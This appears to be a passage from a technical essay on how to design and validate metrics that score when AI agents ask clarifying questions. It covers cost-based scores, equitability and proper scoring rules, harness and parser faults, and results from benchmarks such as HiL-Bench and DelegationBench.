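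The most widely used metric in that field fails this test. It averages the error rate among the answers the classifier gives over all possible confidence cutoffs. Suppose two classifiers each make six predictions and get two wrong. The first makes its errors on its most and least confident predictions, and the second on its second and fourth most confident. The first has the better ordering, because an error has lower confidence than a correct prediction in 50% of pairs, compared with 38% for the second. But the metric ranks the second classifier higher, because its average error rate is 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the first.

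The cause is the denominator, which counts only the cases the classifier answers. When it answers only its most confident case, an error on that case gives an error rate of 100%. Traub and colleagues instead divide by all the cases, including those the classifier declines. The averages become 0.19 and 0.22, and the first classifier scores better. This change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six real data sets. Metrics that divide by the number of questions an agent asked can be distorted in a similar way.

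The next table applies the seven requirements to the main metrics for asking. Each metric meets the requirements its row does not mention. For the floor requirement, the table assumes the evaluator publishes the best score of any constant policy. Without that number, a reader could mistake an accuracy of 80% or an F1 of 0.67 for skill.

| Metric | Requirements it fails, and why |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the decision to ask | Break-even: the best policy asks above a 50% chance of error at any price. Idle questions: a leading question counts as correct even if the error follows. Silent decisions: a large loss counts the same as a small one. |
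| F1 | Break-even: the best threshold is half the agent's own F1. Idle questions and silent decisions: as for accuracy. |
| Balanced accuracy | Break-even: the best threshold is the need rate. Idle questions and silent decisions: as for accuracy. |
| Ask-F1, as published | Floor: always-ask has no fixed list of questions, so nobody can calculate its score in advance. Break-even: the threshold rises with the agent's score. Grouping and idle questions: repeats raise the score. Silent decisions: success on the task does not count. |
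| Reward alone | Floor: always-ask ties with perfect asking. Break-even: the best policy asks whenever an error is possible. |
| Loss prevented per query | Needed questions: once every question is a needed one, another adds nothing. Break-even: the best policy asks only its surest question. Grouping: always-ask scores 200 if it sends one message. Silent decisions: the remaining errors do not count. Reference: a weaker agent has more loss to prevent. |
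| Reward under a fixed budget | Break-even: unused questions earn nothing, so the price has no effect. Grouping: if the budget counts messages, one message can cover everything. |
| Total cost, charged per message | Floor, break-even and grouping: one message settles all 100 decisions for a single charge, so always-ask ties with perfect asking. |
| Total cost, averaged over prices | Break-even: for a fixed policy, the average acts as one price near the middle of the range. |
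| Gain over the agent's own unaided run | Reference: an agent that does worse alone has more to gain. |
| Total cost at the real price, charged per message and per item | None. |
| Relative value with the same price and charges, and a fixed reference model | None. |

The last two rows require a realistic price and a way to measure the outcome of every decision, which a designer may not have. When the price and reference model are fixed, relative value is total cost on another scale, so the two rows differ only in presentation.

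The break-even requirement eliminates the most metrics. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) derives how a weather forecaster should act to maximise various standard scores. For Gilbert's ratio, which ranks forecasters in the same order as F1, the best threshold is h/(2h + m + f), or half of F1, where h is the number of hits, m the misses and f the false alarms. The example agent should therefore ask above a 36% chance of error, and a less skilful agent with an F1 of 0.4 should ask above 20%. When the chance of error is 30%, the example agent maximises F1 by staying silent and the less skilful agent by asking, although the burden of a question and the harm of an error are the same in both cases.

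Setting separate targets for two rates doesn't solve the problem. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, aims each year for its fire-weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events, with no more than 40% of the warnings false. If, late in the year, the warnings have caught well over 70% of events but too many have been false, the best way to meet the target is to warn only when a fire-weather event is almost certain. If the same targets were applied to questions, the example agent would pass, with rates of 80% and 33%, and the cautious agent would fail, with 100% and 62%, even though the cautious agent's total cost at c = 1 is lower.

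Taggart and colleagues propose penalties that keep the threshold fixed. The penalty is α for a miss and 1 − α for a false alarm, and the forecaster should warn when the probability exceeds 1 − α. For asking, 1 − α is c/L, so at c = 1 the penalty is 0.9 for a missed question and 0.1 for a needless one. The example agent's total penalty is 4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 4.4, and the cautious agent's is 32 × 0.1 = 3.2. Multiplying by L gives 44 and 32, exactly the amounts by which their total costs exceed that of perfect asking. A designer who has labels but no measured rewards could use these penalties, provided that errors are about equally harmful and the agent uses the answers.

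### One scale, and a floor for each agent

The floor and the reference requirement can appear to contradict each other. On the fixed scale from the section on baselines, the stronger agent's never-ask policy scored 0.75, far above the 0 scored by the reference model's better constant policy.

The solution is to keep the scale fixed but calculate a separate floor for each agent. At c = 1, the stronger agent's better constant policy is never-ask, with a cost of 40, so its floor is 0.75, which is also its score. The example agent scores 0.45 with a floor of 0. The weaker agent scores −0.56, also with a floor of 0, because it would do better by always asking. A user choosing by score would pick the stronger agent, but only the example agent gained from choosing when to ask, because only it scored above its floor.

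### Why the two constant policies cannot always tie

If a score always ranks a policy with a lower expected cost higher, it can't give always-ask and never-ask the same score at every price. This conflicts with a requirement that might seem fairer, which is to score the two equally because neither uses any judgment.

The running case proves this, whatever formula the score uses. A score that follows cost must rank always-ask higher at c = 1, where always-ask has the lower cost, and never-ask higher at c = 6, where never-ask does. It can rank them equally only at c = 2, where their costs are equal.

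Relative value follows cost, so its values for the constant policies separate on both sides of the tie:

| Query price | Always-ask | Never-ask | Random mixture, asking 24% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −11.25 | −8.55 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −5 | 0 | −1.20 |

At c = 1, for example, never-ask costs 100 more than always-ask, and perfect asking saves 80, so never-ask scores −100/80 = −1.25.

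No entry can be above 0. A policy that asks with probability r has an expected cost of r · 100c + (1 − r) · 200, which is a weighted average of the two constant policies' costs and so can't be lower than both. A designer can therefore guarantee that no constant policy or random mixture of the two scores above the floor at any price, but in general can't make them all score exactly at the floor.

One way around this is to replace every negative score with 0. Both constant policies then score 0 at every price, but the score no longer reflects differences in cost below that floor. At c = 0.2, the example agent's −1.55 and never-ask's −11.25 would both become 0. On a small test, a random policy's expected score would be above 0, because its lucky results would still count while its unlucky ones would not. An agent already below the floor could also take risks without lowering its score. *Optimal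 Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives a related warning that when scores from several tasks are added up and the total is cut off at fixed limits, the total may not reward honest reports even if each task's score does.

### What equitable scores assume

Weather forecasters have nevertheless treated equal scores for all unskilled forecasts as a virtue. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) gives Gandin and Murphy's 1992 definition of equitability, which has two conditions. First, all constant and random forecasts have the same expected score. Second, the score is a weighted sum of the four counts (hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives), with weights that may depend on how common the event is but not on the forecaster's results. Gandin and Murphy showed that only Peirce's index, H − F, and linear functions of it meet both conditions.

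A short calculation shows why there is so little choice. Let A be the difference between the weights for a hit and a miss, and B the difference between the weights for a correct silence and a needless question. Compared with never-ask, always-ask gains A on a share p of decisions and loses B on the rest. The two policies tie only if

pA = (1 − p)B.

With a need rate of 0.2, the constant policies score equally only if A is four times B, as in balanced accuracy. The cost formula gives that ratio only at c = 2. Any weighted sum that gives the constant policies equal scores therefore sets the query price at pL, even if the designer did not intend this.

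An agent maximizes Peirce's index by asking whenever its chance of error is above the need rate. When 20 of 100 decisions need help, asking on a decision with a chance of error q adds q/20 to the expected hit rate and (1 − q)/80 to the expected false-ask rate, and the first is larger when q is above 0.2. Taggart and colleagues object that this threshold is very low for rare events. If only one decision in 100 needed help, an agent would score best by asking whenever its chance of error was above 1%, even if a question did a tenth as much harm as an error.

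They also object that the threshold moves as the forecaster learns how common the event is. Under one published rule, a forecaster with no prior knowledge warns when the probability of the event exceeds (h + m + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases so far. An agent following this rule would start with a threshold of 50%, which would fall to 25% after ten decisions, two of which needed help, and to 20.6% after all 100 decisions in the running case. At c = 1, the agent should have asked whenever the probability that it needed help was above 10%, from the first decision to the last.

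Hogan and colleagues defend the first part of the definition with an argument about rankings. If one random forecaster has a higher expected score than another, a forecaster with real skill could score between the two, and would then gain by switching to the first one's random guessing. This can happen with F1. When half of the tasks need a question, an agent that asks on 10% of all tasks and is right every time has an F1 of 0.33, while an agent that asks at random on 90% has an expected F1 of 0.64.

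The argument is convincing if the score is meant to measure only skill, but much weaker if the score is meant to reflect cost. In the running case at c = 1, an agent that asks ten questions, all of them needed, still makes ten errors and has a total cost of 110. A random mixture that asks 90% of the time has the same expected cost, and always-ask costs 100. The first agent is better at recognising when it needs help, but its user would do just as well with the random mixture and slightly better with always-ask.

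Hogan and colleagues also show that dropping the second part of the definition allows equitable scores that are not weighted sums. Such scores help with rare events, where weighted sums become uninformative, but they don't resolve the conflict with charging for queries, because the proof above covers scores of any form.

Scores can also fail to be equitable on small samples. Hogan and colleagues find that Gilbert's second ratio, which subtracts the hits expected by chance and is now called the equitable threat score, has an expected value for random forecasts that is always above zero and falls below 0.01 only with more than about 30 cases. Some other scores need far more data. With 1,000 cases and a 2% event rate, two of them give random forecasts an average of about −0.5 instead of 0, and the error stays above 0.01 until the sample exceeds 25,000. An evaluator who relies on a zero point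 should simulate random policies on a test with the same number of cases as the real one.

### When the agent reports a probability

When an agent reports how likely it is to go wrong, an evaluator can score the reported probabilities, usually with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, an agent does best on average by reporting what it believes. Using a proper rule matters even if nobody is trying to game the score. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whatever their effect on the forecaster.

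A proper score cannot also be equitable. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove this for scores that average a separate penalty for each forecast. Let r be the reported chance of error. The penalty is S₁(r) if the decision did need help and S₀(r) if it did not. An agent that believes the chance is q expects a penalty of

(1 − q) · S₀(r) + q · S₁(r).

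For a proper score, this must be lowest at r = q. The slope there is zero, which gives

S₀′(r) / S₁′(r) = −r / (1 − r) for every r.

For an equitable score, always reporting the same r must give the same average penalty whatever r is. With a need rate of p, that average is (1 − p) · S₀(r) + p · S₁(r). It must not change with r, so

S₀′(r) / S₁′(r) = −p / (1 − p) for every r.

The first ratio changes with r and the second does not, so no score can satisfy both equations.

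We can also see this without calculus. An agent that knows only the need rate believes it has a 20% chance of error on every decision. Under a strictly proper score, always reporting 20% must therefore score better than always reporting any other number. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, always reporting 20% gives an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for always reporting 0%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.80 for 100%.

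The proof assumes that each penalty depends only on its own forecast and outcome. This leaves out many skill scores, which compare a forecaster with a reference calculated from the same data. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the result also holds for those scores but do not prove it. They also note that turning a proper score into a skill score often makes it improper. For example, if the reference comes from the test data, the Brier skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the reference from other data, which is another reason to fix the reference in advance.

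The theorem does not apply directly to an agent that can only ask or stay silent. Peirce's index is equitable for such decisions, and Jolliffe and Stephenson consider equitability highly relevant to yes-or-no forecasts. But the second argument still applies. Under the break-even rule, an agent that knows only the need rate should prefer one constant policy to the other at every price except the one where they tie. A score that makes the rule optimal can therefore rate the two policies equally only at that price.

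A yes-or-no score has this one exception because it uses a single cost-loss ratio. The Brier score has no exception because it amounts to an average over every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1, as Richardson's work on forecast value showed, and the constant policies tie at only one of those ratios.

Unskilled forecasts have different scores, so Jolliffe and Stephenson recommend requiring a forecaster to beat the best of them. This is the floor requirement, and a weaker comparison can mislead. At c = 0.2, the example agent scores 44.8 (lower is better), far better than the 156.8 of a random mixture that asks equally often, but it fails the floor requirement because always-ask scores 20.

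### Paying an agent to find out

Proper scores reward honest reports, but an agent can honestly report that it doesn't know. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) ask which proper score gives an expert the most incentive to gather more information. The expert has to predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin, and every probability of heads is equally likely at the start. Today the expert can toss the coin as often as it likes, paying c per toss. It then reports a probability and receives a reward that depends on tomorrow's result.

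The two extremes are this model's constant policies. An expert that never tosses reports 1/2, and one that tosses forever learns the exact probability. A proper score gives both experts their best available reward for reporting honestly, as both do. Proper scores differ in how many tosses they make worthwhile.

Let R(x) be the expected reward for honestly reporting x. After n tosses, one more is worth about

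x(1 − x) · R″(x) / (2n²).

The expert stops when the expected gain from another toss falls below c, after about √(x(1 − x)R″(x)/(2c)) tosses. The second derivative R″ measures how sharply R curves upwards around the current belief. Where R is nearly straight, learning a little more hardly changes the expected reward.

To compare scores fairly, Neyman and colleagues set the reward for reporting 1/2 at 0 and the average reward of an expert who knows the coin exactly at 1. With this scaling, a score based on squared error has R″ = 24 everywhere. If each toss costs 0.0001, the expert tosses a coin that seems fair about 173 times and one that seems to land heads 10% of the time about 104 times. The average error is about 2.6 percentage points. If each toss costs 0.01, the expert makes a tenth as many tosses and the average error rises to about 8.4 points.

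Their main theorem says that for small c, under some smoothness conditions, the average error is proportional to c^(1/4) times an index,

∫ (x(1 − x) / R″(x))^(1/4) dx, taken from 0 to 1.

A lower index means a smaller error. The index is 0.279 for the squared-error score, 0.260 for the logarithmic score and 0.253 for the best possible rule, which the paper derives. Switching from squared error to the best rule would reduce the average error by about 9%, and switching to the logarithmic score would achieve most of that reduction.

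This theory addresses a different problem from that of a query-cost metric. The expert bears the cost of its own tosses, and nobody else cares how many it makes. Precision is also valuable for its own sake, so another toss always raises the expected reward before its cost is subtracted. Rewarding precision this way violates the requirement on idle questions when the answer only serves a decision. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of error, and an investigation would change that to 40% or 60% with equal probability. At c = 1 it should ask the oracle in either case, so the investigation is useless, yet it would improve the Brier score by 0.01 on average.

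### The strongest incentive is at the tie price

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies a model closer to asking decisions. The agent chooses once whether to make an effort. If it does, it receives a signal and updates its belief. Otherwise it keeps its prior belief. The score must be proper. It must also stay within a fixed range, because otherwise the designer could strengthen any incentive by multiplying the score. The designer aims to maximise how much the signal raises the agent's expected score.

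For a single quantity, the best score is a bet on whether the truth will be above or below the prior mean. The expected reward, plotted against the agent's belief, is a V with its lowest point at that mean. The designer needs to know only the mean, not how informative the signal is. Quadratic scores can do much worse. If the best rule gives an incentive of 0.1 on a scale of 1, the quadratic rule guarantees only 0.01.

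Under a query-cost score, an agent does best to ask when q, its probability that it needs help, exceeds c/L, where c is the price of a query and L is the loss from not asking when help is needed. By the result of Li and colleagues, the agent has the most reason to learn which decisions need help when this threshold equals the prior mean, which here is the need rate p. The price is then c = pL, at which always-ask and never-ask tie.

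The example agent shows how large the effect can be. It sorts the 100 decisions into 24 with a two-thirds chance of error and 76 with a chance of about 5%. Before sorting, every decision has a chance of 20%. Suppose the designer rescales each score so that the worst possible mistake on a decision costs 1. These are the average gains from sorting:

| Score | Gain per decision from sorting |
|---|---|
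| Total cost at c = 1 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.07 |
| Total cost at c = 2, the tie price | 0.14 |

If examining a decision took effort worth 0.1 on this scale, only the score at the tie price would make it worthwhile.

For a developer training an agent, this conflicts with the break-even requirement. Training at c = 2 gives the strongest incentive to tell decisions apart, but it teaches the agent to ask only above a 20% chance of error. If the real charge is 1, the agent should ask at 15% but won't. The developer could instead train the agent to report probabilities under the Brier score, accept the weaker incentive, and apply the real threshold of 10% afterwards. That works only if the reported probabilities are reasonably accurate near 10%.

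Li and colleagues find that when an agent reports on several quantities, averaging the separate scores can remove most of the incentive for effort. In symmetric problems, the best rule scores the agent only on the quantity whose signal was most surprising. Suppose there are 100 fair coins, and one effort has a 1% chance of revealing each result. Averaging 100 separate bets gives an incentive of 0.005. Scoring only the most surprising coin gives 0.32, because the effort has a 63% chance of revealing at least one result.

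Scoring an agent only on its most surprising discovery would be a poor choice for asking decisions. That rule suits a single effort that informs the agent about everything at once, but an agent with 100 decisions has to examine them one by one. It could get full marks for one question that was sure to find an error, while the other 19 errors were ignored. Adding up the cost over all the decisions gives a weaker incentive per unit of score, but it counts every error.

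## Running the test and reporting it

An evaluator can check most of these requirements before running any model. The test uses scripted policies, which are short programs that follow a fixed rule for when to ask. It starts with the two constant policies, always-ask and never-ask, whose scores the evaluator can calculate using only arithmetic.

### On paper

The evaluator records the number of decisions, the need rate, the loss per error and the query price, then calculates the metric's value for always-ask, never-ask and perfect asking. In the running example with c = 1, their total costs are 100, 200 and 20.

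The metric fails if either constant policy matches or beats perfect asking, unless asking a question is worse than the error it prevents. To fix the metric, the evaluator should first make sure the formula counts the true reward on every decision and penalizes every question. If it already does both, the problem is probably the tasks, and the evaluator should add some that need no question. HiL-Bench needs such tasks because none of its current ones is fully specified.

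Each repair changes the other figures, so the evaluator has to recalculate them. For example, if the running case gains 100 decisions that need no help, always-ask's total penalty rises from 100 to 200, the same as never-ask's.

If a constant policy beats the agents under test but does not beat perfect asking, the result is a finding about the agents. The evaluator should publish it and leave the metric unchanged.

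### In the real harness

Next, the evaluator runs both constant policies through the software that will test the agents. The results should match the figures calculated on paper, and any difference suggests an error in the software.

Step limits are a common cause. If a question and a decision each take one step and the limit is 150, always-ask finishes only 75 of the 100 decisions. Its cost would be 75 if the score covers only finished decisions. The oracle can also make mistakes. The simulated person in HiL-Bench rejects about 9% of valid questions. At that rate, always-ask would make 1.8 errors on average in the running case, and its cost would rise from 100 to 118.

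The parser, which turns a model's text into tool calls, can greatly change a result. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) tested one small coding model on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, varying only the prompt template and the parser. The model scored 0.00 with the documented settings and 0.96 with a template and parser made for it. Changing both recovered 196 of 200 calls, but changing either one alone recovered none. In the failing setup, 166 of the 200 responses contained a well-formed call that the parser missed.

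This fault makes any model look like never-ask if agents ask for help through a tool call. If acting requires a tool call, the model appears to hold back every time, and it would score exactly 50 on the matched pairs that Liu and Han built from the same leaderboard. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) describes a similar fault in software that runs models locally, where the server refuses a request that includes tools and the evaluation records that the model made no call.

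A scripted policy can miss both faults if it sends its questions directly to the oracle. It should write them as text in the model's format, so that they pass through the parser. The policy never contacts the model server, so the evaluator also has to search the logs for refused requests.

### When the scaffold suppresses questions

A model's scaffold, the prompts and control software around it, can stop it from asking questions even when every call gets through. Trinh and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in several coding harnesses with default settings. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity have their own tools for asking the user, and OpenCode used a custom one. All of them asked few questions, which the researchers attribute partly to scaffolds that strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to implementation.

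The same models had done much better in SWE-Agent, the research harness that *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* used. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of tasks within three attempts in SWE-Agent, compared with 7% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27% in SWE-Agent, compared with 3% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5's published precision and recall in SWE-Agent imply that it asked about 3.8 questions per task, compared with 0.5 per attempt in Codex. The two studies may not have used the same tasks, and the harnesses differ in more than how they treat questions. Still, someone who saw only the Codex result could easily conclude, wrongly, that GPT-5.5 hardly ever asks questions.

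Small changes in wording also had different effects in different harnesses. The tuned instructions at first let agents skip a question if they thought the code contained the answer. Removing that permission improved Claude Code's success rate by 22% but had no effect on Codex's, because Codex was already asking about as much as it could.

To check for suppression, an evaluator can instruct the model to ask at every decision and count the questions that reach the oracle. If too few arrive, the transcripts should show whether the model ignored the instruction or the scaffold blocked its questions. If the scaffold blocked them, the first fix is to provide a question tool that works at every stage of the task. But if users will run the agent in that same scaffold, the evaluator should leave it unchanged and report the score as a joint result for the model and scaffold.

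### Six more policies

The constant policies can't reveal every weakness in a metric. The next six policies test for the faults described in earlier sections, and each takes at most a few lines of code.

| Policy | The metric fails if | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture at the agent's own asking rate | A policy that asks equally often, but in better places, does not score higher | Count errors on every decision, then look for tasks where help matters more at some points than at others |
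| Ask first, then stop | It beats the random mixture although each answer settles only one decision | Shuffle the decisions, or publish this policy as a baseline if the order is fixed |
| Everything in one message | It gets every answer for little more than the charge for one | Add a charge for each item |
| Perfect asking plus repeated questions | The repeats raise the score | Credit each item once and charge for each repeat |
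| One safe question | It scores as high as perfect asking | Add up losses over all decisions instead of averaging over questions |
| A rule that reads surface cues | It scores higher than most of the agents | Add matched pairs that differ in one fact, and score both halves |

The last policy, a surface-cue rule, takes the most thought. It might ask whenever a task contains "delete" or "pay" and otherwise act. The evaluator should write the rule after reading half the tasks and run it on the other half, because a rule fitted to the test tasks will score higher on them than on new ones.

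### How large the noise is

A policy that tosses a coin on every item should average 50 on the 223 pairs from Liu and Han, and 95% of runs would score between about 45 and 55. Each half of a pair is right with probability 1/2, so a pair's average has a standard deviation of √(1/8), or 0.354. Dividing by √223 gives a standard error of 2.4 points.

The true standard error is somewhat higher because the 223 pairs share only 151 complete items. If one coin toss on a shared item counts in two pairs, the standard error rises to 2.7 points. Liu and Han allow for this by resampling the 151 items instead of the pairs. Always-ask and never-ask have no such noise because each is right on exactly one item in every pair.

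Total cost is noisier. Suppose the example agent faces another 100 decisions, again with 20 that need help, and its hit rate and false-ask rate stay at 0.8 and 0.1. The variance of its total cost at c = 1 is

20 · 0.8 · 0.2 · (L − c)² + 80 · 0.1 · 0.9 · c² = 259.2 + 7.2 = 266.4,

so the standard deviation is about 16. Nearly all of it comes from the number of missed errors. The agent's cost of 64 is therefore only a little over two standard deviations below always-ask's 100. The cautious agent's lead of 12 points over the example agent is well within the noise. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, it would take about 800 decisions for that lead to reach two standard errors.

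Repeating the same tasks averages out variation between runs but not between tasks, so an evaluator who wants narrower intervals usually needs more tasks.

### A keyword rule that beat eight models

Constant policies do the same thing whatever the task. A rule based on a few words in the task can do much better without using the facts that should settle the decision. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) demonstrates this with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

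Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. In one scenario, the proposed action moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the thumbnail permanently.

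Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The majority chose "act" for 69 of these and "ask for permission" for 71. An always-act policy therefore agrees with the majority on 46.3% of the 149 scenarios, and an always-ask policy on 47.7%.

Pochampally then wrote a three-line keyword rule. It requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. Otherwise it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. The table compares it with ten models, each of which judged every scenario five times. The last three columns come from follow-up tests, which used 48 of the scenarios and did not include the rule.

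| Policy or model | Agreement with annotators | Pairs with less acting in the more cautious version (of 48) | Largest shift between formats (points) | Asks when judging | Asks when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 22 | 23.8 | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 24 | 17.1 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Keyword rule | 69.1% | 9 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 27 | 11.7 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
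| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 29 | 4.2 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 30 | 30.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 31 | 8.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 34 | 17.5 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 27 | 8.3 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 31 | 47.5 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 27 | 52.5 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Always-ask | 47.7% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
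| Always-act | 46.3% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Gemini models agree with the annotators more often than the rule does, even though the rule makes the same decision on both versions of 39 of the 48 pairs. Of the models, those two also change their behavior between versions in the fewest pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ranks first on agreement, acts equally often in both versions of each of the 12 pairs about stakes.

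Pochampally wrote the rule as a counterexample after seeing the benchmark, so 69.1% probably overstates how well it would do on new scenarios. With 149 scenarios, the standard error is almost 4 points, so the rule's lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is meaningless. But the argument doesn't depend on exact ranks. A rule that ignores most of the relevant changes can score about 20 points above the constant policies, so a model's agreement score can't show that the model detected those changes.

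The labels are also uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.54 for whether to act and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses. When two annotators agreed, the third matched them 74–80% of the time. The best model's 73.4% is close to that range, so these labels may leave little room to separate good models.

### Testing the pair count

The count of pairs needs testing too. Each model judged every scenario five times, so a policy that chose by coin toss would, by chance, act less often in the more cautious version of 18 pairs on average, twice the keyword rule's count.

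Subtracting the pairs that move in the wrong direction fixes this, because the coin then scores 0 on average. No model had more than two such pairs, so the models' counts fall only to between 20 and 32, while the rule's count stays at 9. The models are clearly responding to something in the pairs.

It is harder to say whether the models respond correctly. When the user had not requested the action, every model acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The share of annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and most annotators still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. Also, 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility changed something besides the intended feature. Without those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to stakes fell from 42 to 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 65 to 100. Writing a pair that differs in only one fact is evidently difficult,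 so someone who has not seen the results should check each pair.

### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally also asked the models the same question in five formats, including reordered options, a policy-style version and an open-ended one. The share of scenarios in which a model chose to act shifted by as much as 52.5 points. Balancing the order of the options brought all ten models closer to the annotators' votes, though only very slightly for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Balancing takes little effort and is a sensible first fix, but the evaluator should still report the spread across formats.

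The drop in asking may matter more to anyone who plans to deploy an agent. In a sandbox with 15 simulated tools, the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios themselves. They could ask the user at any turn, but all ten asked less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had asked more than any other model when judging, but in the sandbox it behaved almost like a never-ask policy.

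The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the drop because several things changed at once. The sandbox did not show the proposed action or mention permission, and the models had to construct their own tool calls. Some of the missing questions may also have been unnecessary. In a separate test with explicit written rules, three of the models made the right decision at least 97% of the time, so a general inability to follow rules is unlikely to be the cause. A metric for agents that act should therefore be calculated from the questions and errors in runs where they act.

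The sandbox also shows how a scripted user can make good questions look useless. Whenever a run ended in a question, the user replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Among the 227 questions from eight models, this reply worked for 97.5% of simple requests for permission but for only a third of questions about timing, which a "yes" doesn't answer.

Scoring the actions caused a similar problem. A program that required every argument to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls to the intended tool (59%). Two reviewers who checked a sample estimated that 94–96% of the calls did what the scenario intended. In a query-cost metric, those false rejections would count as errors and make asking look more valuable than it was.

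### What to publish

Pochampally recommends reporting agreement, response to pairs, format effects and behaviour with tools separately, without a combined score. That is right for quantities with no common unit. Errors and questions do have one if somebody has set a realistic price, so a total cost can appear beside them. A compact report for the running case would look like this:

| Policy | Loss from errors | Messages / items | Total cost at c = 1 (95% range) | Relative value at c = 0.2 / 1 / 2 / 6 |
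|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-ask | 200 | 0 / 0 | 200 | −11.25 / −1.25 / 0 / 0 |
| Always-ask | 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 / −5 |
| Random mixture, asking 24% of the time | 152 | 24 / 24 | 176 (141–211) | −8.55 / −0.95 / 0 / −1.20 |
| Example agent | 40 | 24 / 24 | 64 (32–96) | −1.55 / 0.45 / 0.70 / 0.20 |
| Perfect asking | 0 | 20 / 20 | 20 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 |

The loss from errors is the shortfall in true reward. If the tasks also give rewards, the report should include their raw total. Each agent needs its own random mixture, matched to its asking rate. The ranges here assume that 20 of the 100 decisions always need help. In a real test that number is an estimate, so never-ask and perfect asking would also have ranges, but the metric would still charge always-ask exactly 100.

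A short note below the table should give:

- the need rate, the loss per error, and who set the query price
- whether the agent knew the price
- the model, the harness and its version, and any step limit
- how often the oracle rejects valid questions or approves wrong plans
- results on matched pairs and on tasks that need no question
- the spread across question formats and across repeated runs

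The relative values also need ranges. At c = 1, the example agent's relative value has a range of about 0.05 to 0.85, so the test supports the claim that the agent beats always-ask but gives little information about the margin.
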